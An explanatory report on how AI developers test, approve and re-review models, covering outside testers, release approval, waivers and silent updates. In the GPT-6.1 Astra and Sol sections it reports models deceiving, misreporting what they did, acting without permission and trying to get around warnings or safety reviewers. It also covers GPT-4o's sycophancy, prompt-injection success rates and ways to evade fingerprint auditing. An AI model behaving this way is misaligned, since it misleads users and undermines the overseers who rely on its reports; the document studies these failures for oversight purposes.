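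Developers usually test a model less when they expect it to pose less risk, which is sensible if they base that expectation on more than the model's size. Other reasons for testing a model less have little to do with the model itself.

Specialist testers are scarce, and developers compete for the same ones. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark before release. Irregular and SecureBio each worked on GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark. A group that spends two or three weeks on every flagship model has little time left to test the mini versions.

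The most informative tests also tend to be the most expensive. Human uplift trials, like the virology trial described earlier, compare people who have an AI model's help with people who do not. Anthropic ran two with Claude Opus 4.6 but none with Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial for any of the nine flagship models it examined. Developers now release models so often that a trial can easily take longer than the time between releases.

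A review can also become shallower when its tests become too easy. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of 35 hacking challenges on the first attempt, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement. In 2025, Anthropic used sets of difficult research tasks to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could automate AI research. For Opus 4.7, it still ran such tasks but based its decision instead on the trend in its models' overall capability and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on employees' experience with the model. Such evidence may be the best available for a flagship model that staff use every day, but it would be weak for a small model that few of them use.

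Commercial pressure affects which tests get done. Reuel and colleagues interviewed staff at for-profit and nonprofit developers for about half an hour each in September 2025. One person at a company said that teams often run social-impact evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called environmental impact a "touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing. Some gaps had a technical cause, since good methods for measuring privacy or the treatment of content moderators barely exist. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but their accounts suggest that not every missing result is due to a technical problem.

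### Shorter testing times

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier models. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its launch in 2023, and one of them said it took two months to discover some dangerous capabilities.

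OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly through automated tests. It said it was confident that its methods were the best it could manage.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose testers find a particular dangerous capability at a steady rate, after 60 days on average. The chance that they find it within *t* days is:

1 − e^(−*t*/60)

They would have an 11% chance in one week, 30% in three weeks and 95% in six months. If automation let them work five times as fast, they would have an 83% chance in three weeks. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much OpenAI's defence depends on which parts of the work automation speeds up. Automation can run a thousand existing questions overnight. At least in 2025, it helped experts much less with thinking of new questions, which the GPT-4 tester's remark suggests was the slow part.

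The Financial Times also reported criticism that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI responded that the versions were basically identical. That may well be right, but a developer can support such a claim by rerunning a few tests on the final version, which takes far less time than a second review.

By 2026, outside testers' access had partly improved. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks, and that outsiders received both early versions and final candidates of GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind reported the same maximum. This is much better than a few days, but it is the longest period for any tester, and others may have had less. STREAM also calls for developers to report how long they had to interpret the results before release, since a test that finishes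 just before a launch can hardly influence it.

### Who gets to test, and what they can see

Outside testers' access to unreleased models is uneven. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research helped check Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment. In 2026, the AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.7, and it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both tested GPT-5.5. The *AI Safety Index* names no government institute among the testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark or Grok 4.1. Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release.

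Such a list can omit a government that tested the model, because some government testers prefer to keep their findings private. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American government requested the limited GPT-5.6 preview to allow time for capability assessments, which is a less routine way of asking for access.

Outside testers may get very different levels of access to a model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's highest level of access was a version without refusal training or filters, and OpenAI also showed the model's reasoning to testers who needed it. Google DeepMind turned off its safety filters for outside testers but did not report offering a version without refusal training. Anthropic gave the British institute its model's full reasoning for the institute's work on misalignment. A tester who gets only the ordinary product may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability,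 so a reviewer should ask what access testers had before relying on a reassuring result.

Who pays outside testers and who controls publication also matter. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time. Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings. Each company has the final say over what appears in its own reports, and OpenAI's testers need permission to publish results from pre-release testing. Paid experts can still do honest work, but when the developer chooses which findings to print, a favourable paragraph in a system card is weaker evidence than a report the testers published themselves.

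The timing of outside tests can limit their value too. OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5.5 finished after many employees had started using the model. Meta's tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use, so the findings could still have affected its decision to let staff use the model.

None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its safety evaluations. Outside testers run new tests on a model, while an independent reviewer checks whether the company ran its own tests properly and drew reasonable conclusions from them. Independent review matters more for mini versions and variants, because they are less likely to get their own outside testers.

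### Extra tests for open-weight models

An open-weight model needs a deeper review before release than a hosted model of similar ability. If the developer discovers a problem after release, it can add a filter to a hosted model but not to copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

OpenAI gave this reason in July 2025 when it postponed its open-weight model to allow for more safety tests. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b that August, its researchers imitated a well-funded attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then testing the result. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of its High threshold in both areas. This test was much more demanding than asking the ordinary model dangerous questions, so it is worth looking for in any open-weight model's report.

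Few other developers have published anything comparable, even for some of the models that most need a deep review. Bowen and colleagues found that DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1, and that Alibaba had reported only basic tests of Qwen-2.5 with safeguards in place. Such tests are the least useful kind for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The 2026 index lists no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3.

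Default behaviour also deserves more attention, since a business that hosts an open-weight model may add no protections. The security company Gray Swan now tests the default behaviour of released models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. With up to 15 prompt-injection attacks, Gray Swan compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan runs the same tests on several models from one developer, so readers can compare those models, which system cards often don't allow. However, the results are available only after the models are released.

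## Approving a release and recording exceptions

Before a model is released, someone has to read the test results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A reviewer needs to know who makes that decision, who can overrule it, and what the decision-maker wrote down, especially if the developer left out some of its usual tests.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the leadership that receives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations as the CEO or someone the CEO designates.

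| Who | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges capabilities and remaining risk, asks for more tests, recommends release or stronger safeguards | Cannot block a release |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | The board may reverse it |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Reviews decisions and requires reports | Does not have to approve a release beforehand |
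| Board of directors | Reverses a decision or orders a different course | Steps in only "where necessary" |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland | Oversees systemic risk for EU purposes | Has no stated power to stop a release |

The group depends heavily on OpenAI's leadership, which it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, and OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster".

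That rule is reasonable because, without it, the advisory group could veto a release just by failing to reach a view, a power nobody had given it, and because one named person is easier to hold responsible than a committee. But the rule also lets OpenAI release a covered model without any recommendation and still comply with its framework. Requiring leadership to give written reasons whenever it acts without the group or against its advice would fix much of this problem. OpenAI currently promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and to publish its own reasoning for major deployments.

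The board can achieve little by reversing a decision once people have downloaded an open-weight model. The committee would need to see the papers for such a model before release for its oversight to have much effect.

Two other records are useful to a reviewer. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also writes a justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. For example, a justification that relies on a filter should no longer apply once attackers find a reliable way past the filter.

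The American government can influence releases but has no general power to approve them. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*, the government asked for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, but when OpenAI fully released the model in July 2026, a White House official denied having given the company a "green light" and said that "no such permission is required or granted". The government does have other legal powers, such as export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models until the department lifted the controls on 1 July.

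Anthropic's approval process has differed from OpenAI's in one useful way. Its October 2024 policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead with a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. This gave the directors a chance to object in time. The officer's approval was not fully independent, since the officer also works for Anthropic. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026, though the officer's judgement still counted in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7.

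### The Deployment Safety Board disputes

The best-known allegations of skipped approval concern an older body, the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up jointly to review major new models before either released them.

In June 2024, the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model without the board's prior review, and said the board had approved the test later. The board may have confirmed that the test was harmless, but its review came too late to protect people who had already used the early version.

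Two further allegations have weaker support. Keach Hagey reported them in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025, drawing on her book about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

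The other allegation is about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said Turbo did not need the joint board's review. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied telling Altman this. If this account is right, Altman misdescribed the legal advice, but the account doesn't establish whether the rules required a review of Turbo or whether Turbo went without one.

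Both accounts come from people involved in the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, so they deserve more caution than the account of the Indian test, where Microsoft confirmed a claim it had first denied. All three disputes could have been much shorter if the joint board had kept a register of each model and feature it approved, with dates, and let OpenAI's directors read it. Toner was right to ask for proof, and a reviewer can make the same request today.

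### When OpenAI held a model back

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence that its reviews can stop work. On 10 August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused any activity involving GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a significant number of research workloads were still on hold later that month. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, who told reporters that staff would wait as long as it took to meet the requirements.

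OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI calls these tests "blocking", which matters because a test that only informs a decision is easy to overlook when a launch is close.

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule or made an exception when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical standard". The framework sets out detailed controls for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI did add strong protections for Astra, including encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation and monitoring of every use that involves tools. To check whether it followed the rule, an outside reviewer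 should ask for the document in which OpenAI defined its Critical standard and the date it decided that Astra met that standard.

The clearest refusal to approve a release came on 28 September, when OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

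The model had become better at persisting when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision is credible partly because OpenAI gave up a flagship launch a day before its developer conference.

These accounts give no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and don't state whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision. Exceeding one's authority is not one of the three risk categories that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework. But the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, so the findings could have come up in a review under the framework or in a separate one.

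### The release of GPT-6.1 Sol a day later

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, after testing it for some of the same faults. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives two of the results.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a computer-use safety stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

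GPT-6.1 Sol did far better than the model it replaced, though it still tried to get around a warning in nearly a quarter of these deliberately hard tests. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, OpenAI also reported seeing no attempts to bypass an automated safety reviewer.

The last column shows the Astra that OpenAI released on 3 September. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6.1 Sol, or only worse than the earlier Astra, without its results on the same tests. OpenAI could reasonably hold a more capable model to a stricter standard, because the same misbehaviour would do more damage. Outsiders would need to see that standard to judge whether OpenAI had treated the two models consistently.

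GPT-6.1 Sol was also close to GPT-6 Astra in ability, matching it on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and coming within 2.1 percentage points of it on a test of computer use. Since OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the approval record for GPT-6.1 Sol should state that model's rating and the reasons for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, has a section on safe deployment, but it is unclear whether the model has a system card or addendum.

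Later releases have clearer records. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October with its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has sections on respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users. It released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, with a full system card on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What a waiver should contain

A waiver is a recorded decision to release a model without some or all of the usual review. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no procedure for granting one. Skipping the required automated tests would be a breach that OpenAI has promised to investigate, but the company can skip the slower expert tests without a waiver. A developer should record both kinds of omission, because each leaves customers who rely on the review without the evidence those tests would have provided.

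OpenAI's framework allows one broad exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Public acknowledgement would be a good requirement for individual waivers too.

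Here is an invented waiver for a compressed model that a developer wants to release on 6 March 2027.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron Mini, 8-bit version, snapshot of 3 March 2027 |
| Reviewed model | Heron Mini, 16-bit version, snapshot of 10 February 2027 |
| Omitted test | Two weeks of outside red-teaming of the biology safeguards |
| Reason | The outside team is unavailable until 15 March. The 16-bit version passed this test in February. |
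| Substitute evidence | No harmful answers to 600 independent biology prompts |
| Compensating safeguards | Biology filters stay on. Only 2,000 vetted business accounts have access, with no fine-tuning or downloads. |
| Approver | The head of safety, by name, with the review group's advice and one member's dissent attached |
| Expiry | 5 April 2027, or sooner if anyone gets past the filters or the developer widens access |
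| On expiry | The developer withdraws the 8-bit version unless it has passed the omitted test |

The waiver should give the real reason the test hasn't been done, even if a technical argument would be more impressive. If the reason is that the outside team is unavailable, the approver can see that the test is still worth doing. The expiry date leaves two weeks for the team's work and another week to read the findings. A waiver tends to become permanent if it doesn't state what happens when it expires.

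The approver should also see an estimate of the risk. With no failures in 600 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/600, or 0.5%. Suppose the vetted accounts make 100 prohibited biology requests a day. Over 30 days, the model could then produce up to this many harmful answers:

100 × 30 × 0.005 = 15

If the filters stop 90% of them, one or two would reach a user. Real attackers may write harder prompts than the testers did, so the true figure could be higher. But the approver can weigh "one or two" against the benefit of releasing three weeks early, which they couldn't do with a form marked "low risk".

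### Signs that approval has become a formality

A long run of approvals is weaker evidence than it looks. If a group approves 20 releases in a row, it could still be one that rejects up to 14% of releases on average, by the same 95% standard. It helps more to look at how the group works:

- Sales staff promise customers a launch date before the group has any results.
- The group receives the final results a few hours before it has to decide.
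- The approval names a model family and leaves out the snapshot and settings.
- Staff respond to a failed test by moving the threshold. A threshold can be wrong, but the time to correct it is before the next model's test.
- Waivers come up for renewal with the same tests still missing.
- Leadership proceeds without the group and gives no written reason.
- Nobody can produce the approval when a director asks for it.

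Reporting lines also matter, because people find it hard to stop a launch their manager wants. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company, and OpenAI placed the safety department under Glaese, whose role covers both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say in launch decisions much earlier, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. It could also make them less independent of the researchers whose models they assess. Safety staff have still held back at least one important model under the new structure, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved about two months after the change.

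## Reviewing a model again when it changes after release

Approval applies to the system as it was reviewed. Developers keep changing their systems afterwards, often under the same name, so the original test results can stop being accurate for the version people are using. A silent update is a change that alters a system's behaviour without a public notice from the developer tied to a named version and date.

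### What can change under one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups changes after release into three layers. The model layer is the weights. The system layer includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), safety classifiers, tools, and the routing that decides which model answers. The surface layer covers differences between a developer's chatbot and its API.

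| What changes | Example | Do current review triggers tend to catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through more training | OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Yes, if capability rises sharply or the developer treats it as a new release |
| Weights, through compression | Groq, a hosting company, serves gpt-oss-120b without stating its numerical precision | Rarely |
| System prompt | Three incidents with Grok on X in 2025 | Rarely |
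| Safety classifiers | Microsoft's Azure adds content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks | Only if an earlier safety report no longer fits |
| Routing | DeepSeek points an old model name at a newer model | Yes, if the newer model counts as a release |
| Tools | A chat model gains the ability to run code | Yes, if the result is a much more capable agent |

Most triggers for review depend on a model being new or more capable. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI promises to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". A new system prompt can change how a model answers everyone, but it is not a release and may not make the model more capable.

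Some changes never reach a reviewer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the three Grok incidents and a bad update for the third. A better trigger for a new review might have caught the bad update, but to stop a rogue employee, a developer has to prevent anyone from changing the live prompt alone.

Changing a model's weights can also break a safeguard even if the safeguard itself stays the same. Some classifiers read a model's embeddings, the internal numbers it uses to represent text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted the embeddings by about one degree, and their classifier went from telling safe and unsafe text apart fairly well to doing no better than chance. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, so monitoring confidence might have revealed little.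 The shifts were artificial, and a real update could change the embeddings less. Even so, developers that use such classifiers should retest them whenever they retrain the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of why the company's review did not prevent this.

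OpenAI's process had four parts. Automated tests measured personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

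The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers were uneasy about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its launch process did not include a sycophancy test. It decided to launch the model because of the good results, despite the testers' vague misgivings.

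The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests count those same ratings, so a model trained to win approval would naturally do well in them. OpenAI also thinks that several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check, so testing them one at a time would not have been enough.

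By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong with the update. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected people to find the change fairly subtle.

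OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also added sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. The promise about testers' judgement matters most, because testers may notice unexpected faults that a sycophancy test would miss.

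A capability trigger would not have helped, because the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published nine days before the rollout, does not track flattery as a risk. OpenAI's later method of replaying past conversations, which it used on GPT-5.6 Sol, would have been more likely to help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that handwritten prompts can miss misbehaviour that is new in a candidate model. But replaying real conversations would have exposed the flattery only if somebody had told the graders to look for it.

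### Matching a served model to its safety tests

The model was called GPT-4o before, during and after the update. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

Abraham and Bucknall examined how widespread this problem is by scoring nine developers and seven hosts, which are companies that run other developers' models for customers. Their 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, safety tests, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Hosts had four questions of their own.

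A single rater scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether the rater had treated similar cases alike. This is useful but weaker than having two people score separately, because someone who has already seen a score may be inclined to accept it.

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. The questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere, so its 22 points were out of 35, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's. Meta kept its hosted service partly closed during the study, which may have lowered its score.

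The most useful result, which the totals don't show, is that the numbers fall quickly between the questions about publishing tests and those about identifying what the developer tested.

| What the developer does publicly | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned names in its API | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
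| Compares the safety of variants, such as standard and mini | 6 |
| Documents a version name that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| States which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the fixed snapshot it tested | 1 |
| Lets an outsider tie a served model to its safety test | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 |

Only Anthropic named a tested snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran its evaluations on the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but those scores don't all describe the model that customers use.

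OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card lacks the one line needed to state whether that snapshot produced the scores.

Aliases, which are general names such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", are riskier still because they move to newer versions. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed them publicly, so they were not strictly silent updates. But a business that built a product on deepseek-chat, tested it once and never read the release notes would have ended up relying on a test of a model it no longer used.

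Model versions are harder to trace in chatbots than in APIs. None of the seven developers that offered both disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used. A regulator who saw a harmful answer in a chatbot could not tell from public information whether businesses were getting the same model through the API.

Hosting practices also differ. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it serves each model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. People may therefore still be using a model elsewhere after its developer has retired it and stopped reviewing it.

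Outsiders could fill some of these gaps by running their own tests, but Abraham and Bucknall count six developers whose terms restrict benchmarking. Cohere bans it outright, and the other five forbid using their services to build competing products, a rule that a company might apply to an independent safety test. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing from such clauses, and the uncertainty about how companies would apply them is alone a fair reason to do so.

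*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a similar conclusion about 13 providers, seven developers and six hosts. No provider's public documents allow a reader to follow a safety evaluation all the way to the served system. The paper also reports four probes of live systems:

- whether a system steers a risky conversation somewhere safer without refusing
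- whether DeepSeek V3 behaves differently at different endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach it
- whether one deployment behaves differently in different languages
- whether answers change over 30 days when the settings should make them repeatable

Behaviour varied by type of response, serving context, language and time. The researchers could not tell what caused the differences, because no public information links the systems to fixed versions. A safety score measured in English may also be wrong for someone writing in another language, even if it came from testing the right model.

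Both studies measure whether outsiders can trace a model to its tests, not whether developers retest their models internally. A developer that retested after every classifier change but published nothing would still score zero on the central question. Six of the nine developers document substantial retesting for major releases, but that is little evidence of whether they retest after smaller changes between releases.

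### Whether a dated name is enough

A dated snapshot should be safer than an alias, because the developer promises to keep it fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this promise using the system_fingerprint field, which OpenAI returned with each API answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, using the same settings and account each time, and collected 69,600 fingerprints.

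The dated snapshot with the fewest fingerprints returned 37, and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any model name. OpenAI has never documented exactly what the fingerprint field means. A new fingerprint may reflect different hardware or server software, with the same weights and almost the same answers. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

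To detect changes in models' answers, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests something in the system has changed. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the providers they contacted replied that they could not share details, and two did not reply.

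Chauvin and colleagues flagged no changes at OpenAI, including in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. This suggests that many of that model's 129 fingerprints had little effect on its answers, though the two studies cover different months. But they observed OpenAI's endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, so by the same 95% standard as before, each endpoint could still change up to 3/6.9, or 0.43, times a year. They also counted only large shifts, to avoid false alarms.

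The method would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, so a business that depends on a model could easily afford it. It works only where the API returns probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints did. It also can't show whether a change made the model less safe, so an alarm should lead to a safety test.

### Proving which version is running

Ristea and Mavroudis describe two ways to link the system that was tested to the one users receive. One is cryptographic attestation, in which the provider runs the model inside sealed hardware that signs each answer along with a record of the weights and settings. An auditor can check that record against the version it tested. This would detect changes to a classifier as well as to the weights, if the record includes both. But the method requires the provider's cooperation and expensive new infrastructure, and it fails if the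 provider controls the whole attestation system.

The other way to detect a change is to fingerprint the model from outside, by sending it prompts and comparing its answers with earlier ones. An auditor can do this without permission. But it gives only a probability that the model has changed, and a provider that recognised the auditor's prompts could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did.

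Replicate, one of the hosts, already identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall rightly take this as evidence that fixed versions are practical, but a customer still has to trust that Replicate is running the version the hash identifies.

Customers cannot reliably learn about a model's setup by asking it. *The name is not the model*, a post on LessWrong, compares two routes for accessing a model. On one route, about one in ten refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged prompt. The model may have generated the rule itself, or a hidden layer may have added it, and the customer cannot tell which.

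A developer's own staff can check whether a model has changed much more easily than outsiders can. They can save hashes of the weights and system prompt with every test result, along with the classifier, routing and tool versions, and compare that record with the live system each day.

### Deciding when to test again

Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change but don't clearly define either word. Developers need a working rule for when to review a model again, which is a separate question from what the law counts as a modified model. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for a new review.

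Under Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger, the developer must fully re-evaluate a model when a change moves benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a new dangerous capability. Under the drift trigger, the developer must update the documentation when answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. Under the component trigger, the developer must make a logged disclosure by a deadline whenever it changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier or the routing. Abraham and Bucknall leave the exact thresholds open.

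Suppose a developer's classifier for screening biology questions blocks too many students, so the developer replaces it without changing the model's weights. The developer runs both classifiers on the same 2,000 requests, of which 400 are dangerous and 1,600 are harmless.

| Result | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests let through | 12 | 24 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 160 | 48 |
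| Correct decisions overall | 91.4% | 96.4% |

An updated classifier can make far fewer mistakes overall but let through twice as many dangerous requests. Han, Jung and Lee warn in *SURE* that an update can raise the average safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had prevented. Their method tests the two versions against each other, then recommends releasing the update, blocking it or passing it to someone more senior.

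*RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure of drift:

*D* = number of requests with a different outcome ÷ total number of requests

Suppose the new classifier allows 118 harmless requests and 16 dangerous ones that the old classifier blocked, and blocks six harmless requests and four dangerous ones that the old classifier allowed. Then *D* is 144/2,000, or 7.2%. Most of those changes are improvements, so *D* is only a reason to look at the 144 requests. If the two classifiers were equally good at stopping dangerous requests, a split as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen only about 1% of the time.

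| Trigger | Developer's invented threshold | Result | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Any change to a classifier | New classifier | Log the version and date |
| Drift | Outcomes differ on more than 5% of requests | 7.2% | Update the safety documentation |
| Capability | Share of dangerous requests blocked falls by more than 2 percentage points | Falls from 97% to 94% | Full re-evaluation |

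All three triggers apply, but a full re-evaluation would waste effort. The weights have not changed, so tests of what the model knows without its safeguards would give the same results as before. The developer should repeat the safeguard tests, have red-teamers attack the new classifier, and keep the old classifier running until the new one stops at least as many dangerous requests. Under a rule based only on the model's own abilities, the developer would have missed the problem.

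The component trigger is the most dependable of the three because staff don't need to measure anything to know that they have changed a part. It should also start the short tests that the other two triggers depend on. The parts of a large service change constantly, so the developer would have to automate those tests.

The drift measure records only the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, so it can miss serious changes in the content of answers. GPT-4o probably answered nearly all the same requests before and after the April update, so *D* could have been close to zero while the answers became much worse. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content as well. It also recommends adding fresh prompts to the fixed set to make it harder for a developer to tune its system to the test.

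A good result for the previous version also doesn't justify skipping the next test. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper, argues from theory and experiments that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update.

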